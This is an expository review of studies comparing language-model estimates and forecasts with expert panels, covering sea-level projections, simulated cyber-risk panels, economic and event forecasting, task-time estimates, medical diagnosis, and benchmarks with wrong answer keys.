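Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, collected estimates from 22 ice-sheet scientists at two workshops in 2018. A question reproduced in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* asks how many millimetres various processes in Greenland will have added to sea level by 2100 if the world warms by 5 °C. For each process, the scientists gave a middle value, a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low. Bamber and colleagues combined the answers for Greenland and Antarctica into these estimates for the warmer of two scenarios:

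| Year | Median rise | 90% range | Top of range divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 12 cm | 1–38 cm | 3.2 |
| 2100 | 51 cm | 7–178 cm | 3.5 |
| 2200 | 130 cm | 5–750 cm | 5.8 |
| 2300 | 225 cm | 14–988 cm | 4.4 |

These ranges combine each scientist's own uncertainty with the differences between scientists. The range for 2300 is 26 times as wide as the one for 2050, but much of the increase comes from growth in the median estimate. The top of the range rises only from 3.2 to 4.4 times the median.

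Lorenz and Fritz report that their simulated panels stayed close to the scientists for early dates and diverged for later ones. This is true in centimetres. In the warmer scenario, GPT-5.1's median was about 5 or 6 cm below the scientists' for 2050 and about a metre below for 2300. But it was roughly half of theirs for both dates. Opus 4.1's median was also about half of theirs for 2050 but was close to theirs for 2300. The gap between the two models did grow in proportion, from near agreement for 2050 to a factor of 2.6 for 2300.

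Across the three studies they repeated, Lorenz and Fritz found that models tended to match experts near a known baseline and differ from them on long extrapolations and open-ended counts, where all the panels were least certain. Some of this pattern follows from how the studies were designed. Every participant in the cyberattack studies, human or simulated, received the same baseline. When the AI in the question could do very little, nobody had much reason to change that number, so the experts hardly disagreed with one another and the models' estimates stayed close to theirs. Disagreement among the experts and the gap between experts and models can both grow as the question moves away from the baseline, even if the model is as good as the experts. Noise in the panel's average adds to this effect, and would do so even if the model were perfect.

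### Restating the question

One clear advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can change a question and ask it again. Lorenz and Fritz did this after both models estimated much lower ransoms than the experts in the ransomware study had.

The researchers asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts all started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas started from 30% of that, or $165,000, because most victims pay nothing. The personas' reading fits the wording at least as well. But the researchers wanted the average among victims who pay, because their risk model accounts for victims who don't pay in a separate step.

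When Lorenz and Fritz restated the question to say so, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. The table gives the first-round medians, in thousands of dollars.

| | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1, original question | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, restated | 575 | 700 |
| Opus 4.1, original question | 175 | 575 |
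| Opus 4.1, restated | 575 | 1,000 |

After the restatement, the gap almost disappeared for GPT-5.1, but for Opus 4.1 it disappeared only at the low end. With the most capable AI, Opus 4.1's estimate went from 23% below the experts' to 33% above. Its ransom estimates rose much faster with AI's ability than the experts' did, which its low starting point had hidden. Ambiguity explains the low starting point but not the faster rise.

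The experts' disagreement didn't reveal the ambiguity, because they had all read the question the same way. The ambiguity showed up in the split within the simulated panels. In their estimates for the least capable AI, GPT-5.1's five personas answered $560,000, $180,000, $180,000, $171,000 and $180,000. The Opus 4.1 panel was also split, but discussion narrowed the gap. Its one persona with the intended reading saw that it was an outlier and lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. The Opus 4.1 personas' submitted reasons didn't reveal the ambiguity either, because the personas mentioned the 30% only in their working.

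Lorenz and Fritz looked for an ambiguity because they had noticed a gap between people's answers and the models'. If people and models misread a question in the same way, this gap will not appear. A fuller test would also reword questions on which people and models agree.

People also misread elicitation questions. Bamber and colleagues discarded the answers of one scientist who had defined the processes differently and another who had misunderstood the baseline. Keeping those answers would have made the panel look more divided about the ice than it was.

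### Adding evidence

If an estimate is wrong because the model lacks knowledge, supplying that knowledge should change it. Lorenz and Fritz reran the sea-level study on GPT-5.1, giving it ice-sheet measurements made after the 2018 workshops. The medians fell by 11–28%. For the warmer scenario in 2300, the estimate fell from 118 to 94 cm.

The change is consistent with missing knowledge but is weak evidence for it. The new measurements, covering six years for Greenland and three for Antarctica, showed the ice sheets contributing almost exactly what the 2000–2010 trend implied. Greenland's departure from that trend was about 0.1 mm, with a margin of error of 0.6 mm. It is hard to see why this should lower a forecast for 2300 by 24 cm, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change is right. A paper with the Antarctic measurements appeared in 2023, and GPT-5.1's training data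 runs to September 2024, so the model may already have been trained on them. The briefing may have changed the forecast only by emphasizing a few uneventful years. Rerunning the study with irrelevant measurements would show how far the estimates move when the briefing adds nothing useful.

The new evidence also moved GPT-5.1's forecast further from the scientists' estimates, which were already higher. This increased its error under the usual scoring, but the larger gap is no reason to think the forecast got worse, because the scientists hadn't seen the measurements when they made their estimates.

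Nobody reconvened the scientists to find out whether the same evidence would bring them closer together, and it might not have. Bamber and colleagues found that experts had become less certain since a similar study in 2012. For the period to 2100, the 90% range for 2 °C of warming was −5 to 73 cm, slightly wider than the earlier panel's range of 10 to 84 cm for 3.5 °C. Between the two studies, researchers had identified new processes that might speed up ice loss. New evidence can show experts how much they were leaving out, so missing knowledge could still be the cause of a spread that stays wide after the evidence arrives.

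### The spread of a simulated panel

In both cyberattack studies that compared them, estimates from five simulated personas varied less than those from real experts, so their spread was a poor substitute for expert disagreement. In Murray and colleagues' study, which compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's personas with nine experts, the experts' combined estimates of total risk also gave more weight to extreme outcomes as the AI became more capable, while the model's showed no clear pattern.

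Discussion narrows the spread further. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz's measure of relative spread fell between rounds from 0.73 to 0.55 for human experts and from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1. For GPT-5.1, whose personas barely disagreed to begin with, it fell only from 0.10 to 0.08.

The choice of model matters more than the choice of persona:

| Average difference, in percentage points | First round | After discussion |
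|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Switching models moved the answer about nine times as far as the final spread of 0.5 points, so a researcher who took that spread as the uncertainty would underestimate it. The personas share the model's learned assumptions, and a new job title doesn't change those much. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters", the panel's averages moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1, whereas the two human groups differed by 16.6 points.

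*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that answers to surveys about computer security also depended on which model was used. Six human experts gave widely varying answers. When different models played the same personas, their answers were rarely similar to each other or to the humans' answers.

Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models as signals of uncertainty. These are better signals than the final spread, but neither is dependable. For example, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 gave nearly the same median for sea level in 2050 in the warmer scenario, but their medians were about half the scientists' median.

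Individuals' ranges are not a good substitute either. An expert who is far from the rest of the panel has some reason to be less certain, and so to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts do this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group's mean. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. On average, the personas were less consistent than the experts.

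### Distance from experts and distance from the truth

These comparisons measure how far a model is from a panel of experts. No one knows the true values, so a model that differs from the experts isn't necessarily wrong. If the two malware groups were answering the same question, at least one of them was off by an average of at least 8.3 points, half the 16.6-point gap between them. GPT-5.1 was closer than that to Group A, so it could be right where the two differ, or it could share a larger error with Group A.

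To decide which scientists to trust, Bamber and colleagues asked each one 16 extra questions about ice whose answers could be looked up, and checked how well the scientist's ranges fitted those answers. For example, about 90% of the true values should fall inside a scientist's 90% ranges. Only eight of the 21 scientists they scored passed a fairly lenient test, and the published estimates use only those eight. Expertise on ice evidently doesn't guarantee sound estimates of one's own uncertainty. Models can take the same kind of test, and Lorenz and Fritz tested theirs on cybersecurity results that were already known.

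Measurements could eventually replace some of the cyber estimates. Murray and colleagues would like controlled studies that compare how often attacks succeed with and without AI. But such studies are expensive, and no one can run a realistic one on the hacking units of powerful states. They also can't measure the effects of an AI that doesn't exist yet, which many of the questions were about. The first sea-level estimates that anyone can check will be the ones for 2050, and only if the world has warmed about as much as the scenario assumed.

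## Estimates and predictions checked against what happened

Nobody can check the sea-level estimates for 2050 yet, but researchers can compare many other estimates with a recorded result, such as last year's inflation rate or the hours a programmer spent on a job. Scoring a model against recorded results prevents random variation and shared mistakes in a panel's judgments from affecting the score.

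Outcomes add a different kind of noise, because many events depend partly on luck. Forecasters usually measure error on yes/no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on an event with a 50% chance, whether or not it happens, and averages 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 on events with a 10% chance.

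A forecast that misses the true probability p by d has an expected score of d² + p(1 − p). The second term, which is due to chance, is largest for events that could easily go either way, and experts may disagree most about those. Even a perfect model's raw error can therefore rise with disagreement. But the chance term is the same for a model and an expert forecasting the same event, so on average it cancels out of the excess error.

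### Economic forecasts

Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks several dozen professional forecasters to predict inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, used this survey to test directly whether forecast errors rise with disagreement among the experts. They gave the language model Qwen the experts' recent forecasts and the actual figures that followed, had it produce a single combined forecast, and compared this with the simple average of the experts' forecasts. They counted a quarter as "high disagreement" if the standard deviation of the forecasts was above its median.

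At the shorter of two forecast horizons (described as one year in some parts of the paper and one quarter in others), the simple average's error was about 50% larger in high-disagreement quarters (p = 0.061), while Qwen's was only about 24% larger. Qwen's error was 4% smaller than the simple average's when experts agreed and 20% smaller when they disagreed, a statistically significant change (p = 0.043). The longer horizon showed the same pattern, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

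This evidence is weaker than it looks. Qwen worked from the experts' forecasts, so it was likely to go wrong when they did. The forecasts also go back to 1999, long before Qwen's training data ends. Experts tend to disagree in dramatic quarters, and people write a lot about those afterwards, so Qwen may have learned the outcomes of those quarters best.

Ren and Wang's measure of error is also a problem because it divides each miss by the actual figure. If experts predict 1% growth and the economy grows by 0.2%, the error is 400%. If they predict 2.8% and it grows by 2%, the error is 40%, although both forecasts were off by 0.8 points. Recessions can push growth towards zero and make forecasters disagree more at the same time, so disagreement and percentage error would rise together even if the misses in points stayed the same.

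Ren and Wang also ran a check that used the exact standard deviation in place of the two groups of quarters. They concluded that Qwen's forecasts of growth at the longer horizon got worse relative to the average as disagreement rose. But the tables for this check list no separate term for disagreement. If the regression had none, the coefficient shows how Qwen's own error changed with disagreement rather than how the gap between Qwen and the average changed.

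Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the same survey in the role of 2,368 different economists. They compared its median answer and the experts' median with the actual figures. Averaging their results for 2013–2023 over inflation, core inflation (which leaves out energy and food), growth and unemployment gives these figures, in percentage points:

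| Forecast for | Spread among experts | Error of the experts' median | GPT-4o's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Next year | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Two years ahead | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Long term | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The experts disagreed more about the distant future, and both they and GPT-4o made larger errors when forecasting it. GPT-4o's raw error almost quadrupled, but its excess error stayed within 0.1 points of zero. The comparison is demanding because the median of more than 50 forecasters is usually more accurate than one forecaster. But GPT-4o had help from its prompt, which included recent economic data and the experts' past medians. It could also have learned the outcomes of these years in training, although its errors were about the same size as the experts' in six later rounds too.

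Within a single horizon, the experts' spread was a much poorer guide to error. For long-term forecasts, the experts disagreed most about unemployment, with a standard deviation of 0.58 points, and the average error was 1.0 points for both the experts and GPT-4o. The spread on core inflation was less than half as large (0.26 points), but both missed by more, 1.3 points. Forecasters who agreed that inflation would stay near the bank's target were wrong when it surged after the pandemic, and so was GPT-4o.

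### Uncertain crowds and divided crowds

Forecasting websites publish a combined forecast for each question, so it is easy to find questions on which the crowd was unsure. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news articles, wrote arguments for and against an event, and averaged six forecasts. They tested it on questions from five such sites. In the table, the scores for questions outside the 30–70% range are estimates calculated from the other two rows.

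| Crowd's forecast | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.25 |
| Below 30% or above 70% | about 0.11 | about 0.04 | 0.25 |
| All questions | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.25 |

The system's raw error was about twice as large where the crowd was unsure as where it was confident, but its error in excess of the crowd's fell from about 0.07 to roughly zero. The chest X-ray results showed a similar reversal, for partly the same reason. On the uncertain questions, the crowd barely beat answering 50% every time, so even a system that did only that would have come within 0.01 of the crowd's error.

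The system also rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the crowd was confident that an event wouldn't happen. Halawi and colleagues suspect this is because safety training teaches models to hedge. If the crowd gives an event a 3% chance, the system gives it 20%, and it doesn't happen, the crowd scores 0.001 and the system scores 0.04, which is worse. Over many such questions, these differences add up to a large gap, even if the system is nearly always on the right side of 50%.

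The researchers had expected the system to beat the crowd more clearly on uncertain questions. Among the questions used to develop the system, it scored 0.199 on the uncertain ones, compared with the crowd's 0.246 (lower is better). Nearly all of that lead disappeared on the final test. A result found by searching for conditions that favour a model therefore needs checking on new questions.

A combined forecast near 50% can come from forecasters who agree or from forecasters who disagree. Suppose ten forecasters all say 50% on one question, while on another, five say 10% and five say 90%. Both groups average 50%, and that average has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens. Each member of the first group also has a squared error of 0.25, but members of the second average (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, because half of them gave the actual outcome a 10% chance.

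If the first crowd is right that the event has a 50% chance of happening, no model can have an expected score better than 0.25. In the second crowd, some people may have information or arguments that the others lack, and a model that could identify which side was right would score 0.01. A model that predicts 50% without any information about the event would do no better than a typical member of the first crowd, but would beat a typical member of the second by 0.16.

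Halawi and colleagues' uncertain questions mix these two kinds, so we can't tell from their results how the system did when forecasters disagreed. For American inflation figures, *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) separately records the probabilities implied by prices on the prediction market Kalshi and the range between the highest and lowest forecasts in a Reuters poll. Researchers could use such data to test whether a model's errors follow the market's uncertainty, the forecasters' disagreement or both.

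In later comparisons, how well models do against people depends heavily on which people and which average are used. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), AI forecasters in tournaments run by the website Metaculus in 2024 and 2025 improved steadily but stayed behind its elite human forecasters. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that a group of models fell well short of a prediction market, although an earlier group of models had matched volunteers who each made one forecast. Traders are harder to beat because they can respond to one another and to new information.

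*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) concludes that ten experts hired by Metaculus were far ahead of OpenAI's o3, based on the experts' median Brier score of 0.0225 and o3's score of 0.1352. But the experts' mean score over 157 questions was 0.1573, which is slightly worse than o3's score if that is a mean, as Brier scores usually are. The experts were within 15 percentage points of the outcome on half of the questions, and most of their average error came from bad misses on a minority of the others. If the ten experts agreed with each other on the questions they missed badly, disagreement would have given no warning of those misses.

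Disagreement among models may not reveal uncertain outcomes either. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score companies' earnings calls. The spread of their scores didn't predict how much financial analysts would disagree about the next quarter, or how wrong the analysts' consensus would be. Combining different forecasters can still help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a weaker forecaster who makes different errors can improve a group more than a stronger one who repeats the others' mistakes. Adding Halawi and colleagues' system to the crowd, at a fifth of the total weight, improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146.

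### How long a task will take

Estimates of how long a job will take can be checked against the time it actually took. Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, on 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. Each ticket described a bug to fix or a feature to add, and recorded a developer's estimate and the time spent. The rank correlation between estimated and actual time was 0.50 for the developers and 0.44 for the model. The model received only the ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar jobs had taken.

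The gap was wider when Anthropic correlated the logarithms of the times, with correlations of 0.67 for developers and 0.46 for the model. Squaring these shows that the developers' estimates could account for 45% of the variation in logarithmic time, and the model's for 21%. Giving the model ten examples of completed tickets raised its logarithmic correlation only to 0.48 and lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

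Claude's estimates were also compressed towards the middle, too high for short jobs and too low for long ones. Correlations don't measure this. If three jobs take 1, 4 and 16 hours and a model estimates 2, 4 and 8, both correlations are perfect, although the first and last estimates are wrong by a factor of two. Developers might disagree most about the middle job, where the model is exactly right.

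Compression alone doesn't show that Claude used its information badly, because some compression is reasonable when information is scarce. If you know almost nothing about a job, the safest guess is the typical time for all jobs. Estimates that minimize squared error have a spread equal to the spread of the actual times multiplied by the correlation between the two. On the logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates should therefore have been a little under half as spread out as the actual times.

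The tickets can't show whether Claude did worse where developers disagreed, because each ticket had only one developer's estimate. The gap between that estimate and the actual time measures the developer's error, not disagreement among developers. Developers may also stretch or hurry their work to fit their estimates, which would make them seem better at estimating than they are.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran a smaller check in February 2026. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to estimate how long a software engineer would have needed for work that METR's staff had done with an AI assistant. On a logarithmic scale, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with 34 estimates by the staff, and they were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's figures. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.68 to 0.91,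 even if the estimates are all independent.

METR notes that 0.83 is higher than both of Anthropic's figures, but the two tests measured different things. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with staff members' guesses about work they hadn't done by hand, so an error shared by both would have raised the correlation. GPT-5 also worked from summaries of completed sessions, including the code, which gave it much more information than a ticket would. It usually estimated more time than the staff did, but without timed work, nobody can tell whose estimates were closer.

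A proper test would have several developers estimate how long each ticket will take, and would time several others doing the work. The spread of the estimates would measure disagreement, while the spread of the working times would show how much workers vary. One programmer may take twice as long as another even if everyone predicted the average correctly. Researchers would need both measures to find out whether a model's error follows experts' uncertainty or just the variation between workers.

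### Population figures

The correct answer to a question about established statistics depends little on luck or a panel's judgment. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health, jobs and salaries, such as what share of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models had to give an estimate and a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

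The researchers corrected this by checking how far off each model was on some of the questions, then widening its ranges on the rest. They say the ranges had to become two to five times wider, but their formula makes them four to ten times wider, because it multiplies the full width of the old range by two to five and extends the new range that far on each side of the estimate.

The models did worst on an American health survey, where their median estimate was 18.0% and the true median was 40.3%. Sampling error can't explain this gap, since the margin of error for a group of 500 people is at most 4.4 points. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models give low numbers when they are uncertain about a health condition.

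They support this by comparing the models with someone who answers 50% every time. The models came closer to the true figure on 97.5% of questions about rare conditions (below 20%) but only 57.8% of questions about common ones (above 50%). Much of this difference comes from the comparison itself. If the true figure is 10%, any estimate from 0% to 49% beats 50%, but if it is 60%, only estimates between 51% and 69% do. The low median is better evidence of a bias.

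In a small trial, web search did not reliably make the models more accurate, which suggests that missing facts were not the whole problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro became significantly less accurate with web access. GPT-5.2's typical error fell by about half, though this could be chance. The models had trouble using the extra information, at least in the form the search tools supplied it.

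Hobor and colleagues collected no human estimates, so their results can't show whether epidemiologists would also have been unsure about the questions the models got wrong. The survey's margin of error is no substitute for expert estimates, because it depends on how many people answered the survey and not on how much experts know. Having ten epidemiologists answer the same 100 health questions from memory would be fairly cheap. If they agreed closely on figures that the models greatly underestimated, the bias would be specific to the models.

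### Predicting the results of experiments

The strongest evidence that experts and models can find different questions hard comes from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, by Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024). They took 200 summaries of recently published experiments and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions. They then asked neuroscientists to pick the real one. The 15 models, all from 2023 or earlier, were counted as choosing the version whose wording they predicted better.

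The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and the 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time. Even the experts who rated their knowledge of the topic highly reached only 66.2%. The models did much worse when they received only the sentences containing the result, so they apparently combined the result with the background and methods.

Luo and colleagues then compared which items were difficult for the models and for the experts. The rank correlation in difficulty averaged 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. If difficulty is normally distributed, a correlation of 0.15 means that the 20% of items experts found hardest would be only about 0.2 standard deviations harder than average for a model. Checking the items experts did worst on would therefore find few of the models' errors.

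The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger. Each neuroscientist judged six of these items, so each item had only about five expert answers, and an item that two of five people got right may not be harder than one that three got right. If the experts' true success rates varied between items with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percentage points, the correlation without this noise would be roughly 0.2 to 0.35. The models' difficulty scores were based on the gap in predictability between the two versions and don't have this noise, so the contrast with 0.75 is partly due to how difficulty was measured.

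These correlations concern difficulty, not disagreement. If 90% of experts are right about one item and 10% about another, the experts agree equally on both, with a Gini impurity of 0.18, though the second item is much harder. Disagreement rises with difficulty only while most experts are right. Once most are wrong, a harder item produces more agreement. A study that scores models against the majority answer can't detect this reversal, because it would count the majority's wrong answer as correct.

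Models may also reach their answers differently from experts. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained models on scientific text in reverse order, and they still did very well on the same test. A neuroscientist would presumably learn very little from reversed text. If models rely on statistical patterns that people don't use, there is less reason to expect them to go wrong where people do.

### Very hard diagnoses

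In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests are worth the cost. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. The system and human physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. A Korean news report by 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main figures:

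| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians did 11 percentage points worse on the very hard cases, while the system did three points better, so its lead grew from 33 points to 47. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, likewise reports that the system was more than twice as accurate on complex cases. The cases that were harder for physicians evidently weren't harder for the system. One possible reason is that the journal publishes its cases with the solutions, so the underlying models could have learned some of the answers if their training data included them.

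The figures measure how often physicians were wrong, not how much they disagreed, and equally difficult cases can produce very different levels of agreement. Suppose 36% of physicians correctly diagnose a case. Two physicians picked at random will agree 54% of the time (0.36² + 0.64²) if the other 64% all name the same wrong disease, but only about 13% of the time if they each name a different one.

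The economic forecasts and the diagnoses seem to support opposite answers, probably because the experts lacked different kinds of information. Forecasters in 2019 could not look up the inflation rate for 2022, so they were missing the same fact as a model without that figure. But a model may have learned about a rare disease from journals that a generalist has never read. Physicians who could use textbooks and the internet diagnosed 36% of the very hard cases, compared with 22% for those who couldn't, so missing facts seem to account for part of their difficulty. Disagreement among physicians on such a case would be a poor reason to distrust the model.

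The choice of experts matters for the same reason. 박 notes an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the physicians in the study were internists and generalists, while a real hospital would give cases this hard to specialists or teams. A specialist would know some of the facts that the generalists lacked, so the system's lead would probably shrink, and a case that most generalists got wrong might be easy for both the specialist and the system.

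## Hard examination questions with wrong answer keys

Microsoft scored its system and the physicians against diagnoses published in a medical journal. Many hard tests for language models instead use new questions, and the experts who write the questions also supply the answers. Few other people can check those answers, and some are wrong.

The usual safeguard against wrong answer keys is to have other specialists answer each question and to keep it only if they reach the question author's answer. This check removes any question on which they don't, whether the key is wrong, the wording is unclear, or the question is just very hard.

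### Agreement as a filter

GPQA, a science test from 2023, is the best-known example. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), biologists, physicists and chemists wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. Experts in the same field matched the author's answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they identified afterwards. Skilled people from other fields averaged 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on each question with full web access. A widely used version, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong.

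A filter like this can catch wrong keys very well. Suppose each expert has a 65% chance of choosing the right answer and about a 12% chance of choosing each of the other three. Two experts will both confirm a right key 42% of the time but a wrong one only 1.4% of the time. If 10% of the keys were wrong at first, about 0.4% of the keys that pass will be wrong.

But the experts' mistakes may not be independent. If the wrong answer is a misconception that half of all experts share, two experts will both confirm it 25% of the time, and about 6% of the surviving keys will be wrong. In both cases, the filter also throws out 58% of the sound questions.

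### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. They filtered questions mainly by difficulty for machines, accepting only those that leading models had failed. Experts then reviewed the questions, but they didn't have to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes.

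Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 100 questions, five of which have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the other 95. Only 19 of those 95 remain after filtering. All five questions with wrong keys also remain, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the key and is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 5% to 21%.

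In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human review and AI analysis to check the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks. In later audits by Phan and colleagues, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. These audits used a different standard from FutureHouse's, and a published paper can contradict an answer that experts still accept.

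Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to correct the whole exam. Experts judged each question and answer, and several models attempted each question eight times to show where a closer look was needed. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs, and a final group chose between them. Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the question writer's explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the number of revisions is higher than the number of wrong answers corrected.

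The table shows four of the models tested on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
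| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

These gains imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions had changed. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on them after correction but only about 40% on the rest. The exam's entry rule may explain this gap, since it let in easy questions only if their keys were wrong. But models also suggested some of the corrections, which could have biased the new answers towards their own. The unchanged questions also include uncertain ones that may still be faulty.

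Wrong keys had also made the models look overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

### Checking only the model's failures

By September 2026, models were good enough that their failures helped identify bad questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. The model failed 98 of them on every attempt. Physicists reviewed these and attributed 86 of the failures to the question or its answer key, four to the grading program and eight to the model.

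One question asks for a ratio of two quantities based on the angles between stars. The author's algebra was right, but an error in the final arithmetic produced a key of −√2, which is impossible because neither quantity can be negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions that reviewers had judged faulty, the model's average score rose from 47.3% (about 96 right answers out of 202) to 78.7% (about 91 out of 116). The score rose because the test had fewer questions, and removing any 86 that the model usually failed would have had much the same effect. The higher score is therefore no evidence that the removed questions were faulty, and the only evidence for that is the reviewers' judgment.

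The reviewers often disagreed too. Two of them independently examined 84 of the 98 questions and gave different verdicts on 24. In 13 of those cases, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled each case, so the final count of eight model errors could easily have been several higher. The reviewers had also read an AI's preliminary review, which may have influenced them.

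Ansari and colleagues' check of another test, CMT-Benchmark, is more convincing because they reviewed all 50 questions, including those where the model's answer matched the key. The test covers condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids. Reviewers were told to outline their own approach before reading the author's solution. They found faults in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one, so this time the test stayed almost the same size. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. However, only one expert reviewed each question, and that expert was free to use AI tools.

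Some of the faults were ambiguous questions rather than wrong answers. A question in a third test, CritPt, asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use. The conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four, so two physicists could disagree without either making a mistake.

### How the meaning of an error changes

As with Resnick and colleagues' imaginary labels, a model that is always right will score 90% on a 100-question test if 10 questions have wrong keys, and all 10 of its apparent errors will be on those questions. The next table compares it with weaker models, assuming that each is as accurate on the faulty questions as on the rest and never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

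| True accuracy | Measured score | Apparent errors | Apparent errors that are right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 55 | 5 (9%) |
| 80% | 72% | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| 95% | 85.5% | 14.5 | 9.5 (66%) |
| 99% | 89.1% | 10.9 | 9.9 (91%) |
| 100% | 90% | 10 | 10 (100%) |

Nearly all of the weakest model's apparent errors are real mistakes, while nearly all of the best two models' apparent errors are mistakes in the key. A score above 90% would be suspicious, because a model could reach it only by repeating some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps after training on a leaked copy.

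Suppose experts disagree about 20 of the questions: the 10 with wrong keys and 10 that are sound but hard. A weak model that answers 40% of each kind correctly will be marked wrong on 16, including four it answered correctly. A perfect model will be marked wrong only on the 10 with wrong keys, so its measured error rate will be 50% where experts disagree and zero where they agree. Disagreement still predicts where the perfect model will lose marks, but those lost marks are a reason to check the key.

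*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could do in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, at first appeared to get several wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was correct in each of these cases, which raised its score to 49 out of 50.

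The remaining problem asks for the equation that produced a curve. None of the five models solved it, but Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution fits the question only loosely. They don't say how many solutions the experts had to correct. Each solution left uncorrected would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points, so four would have reduced it from 98% to 90%.

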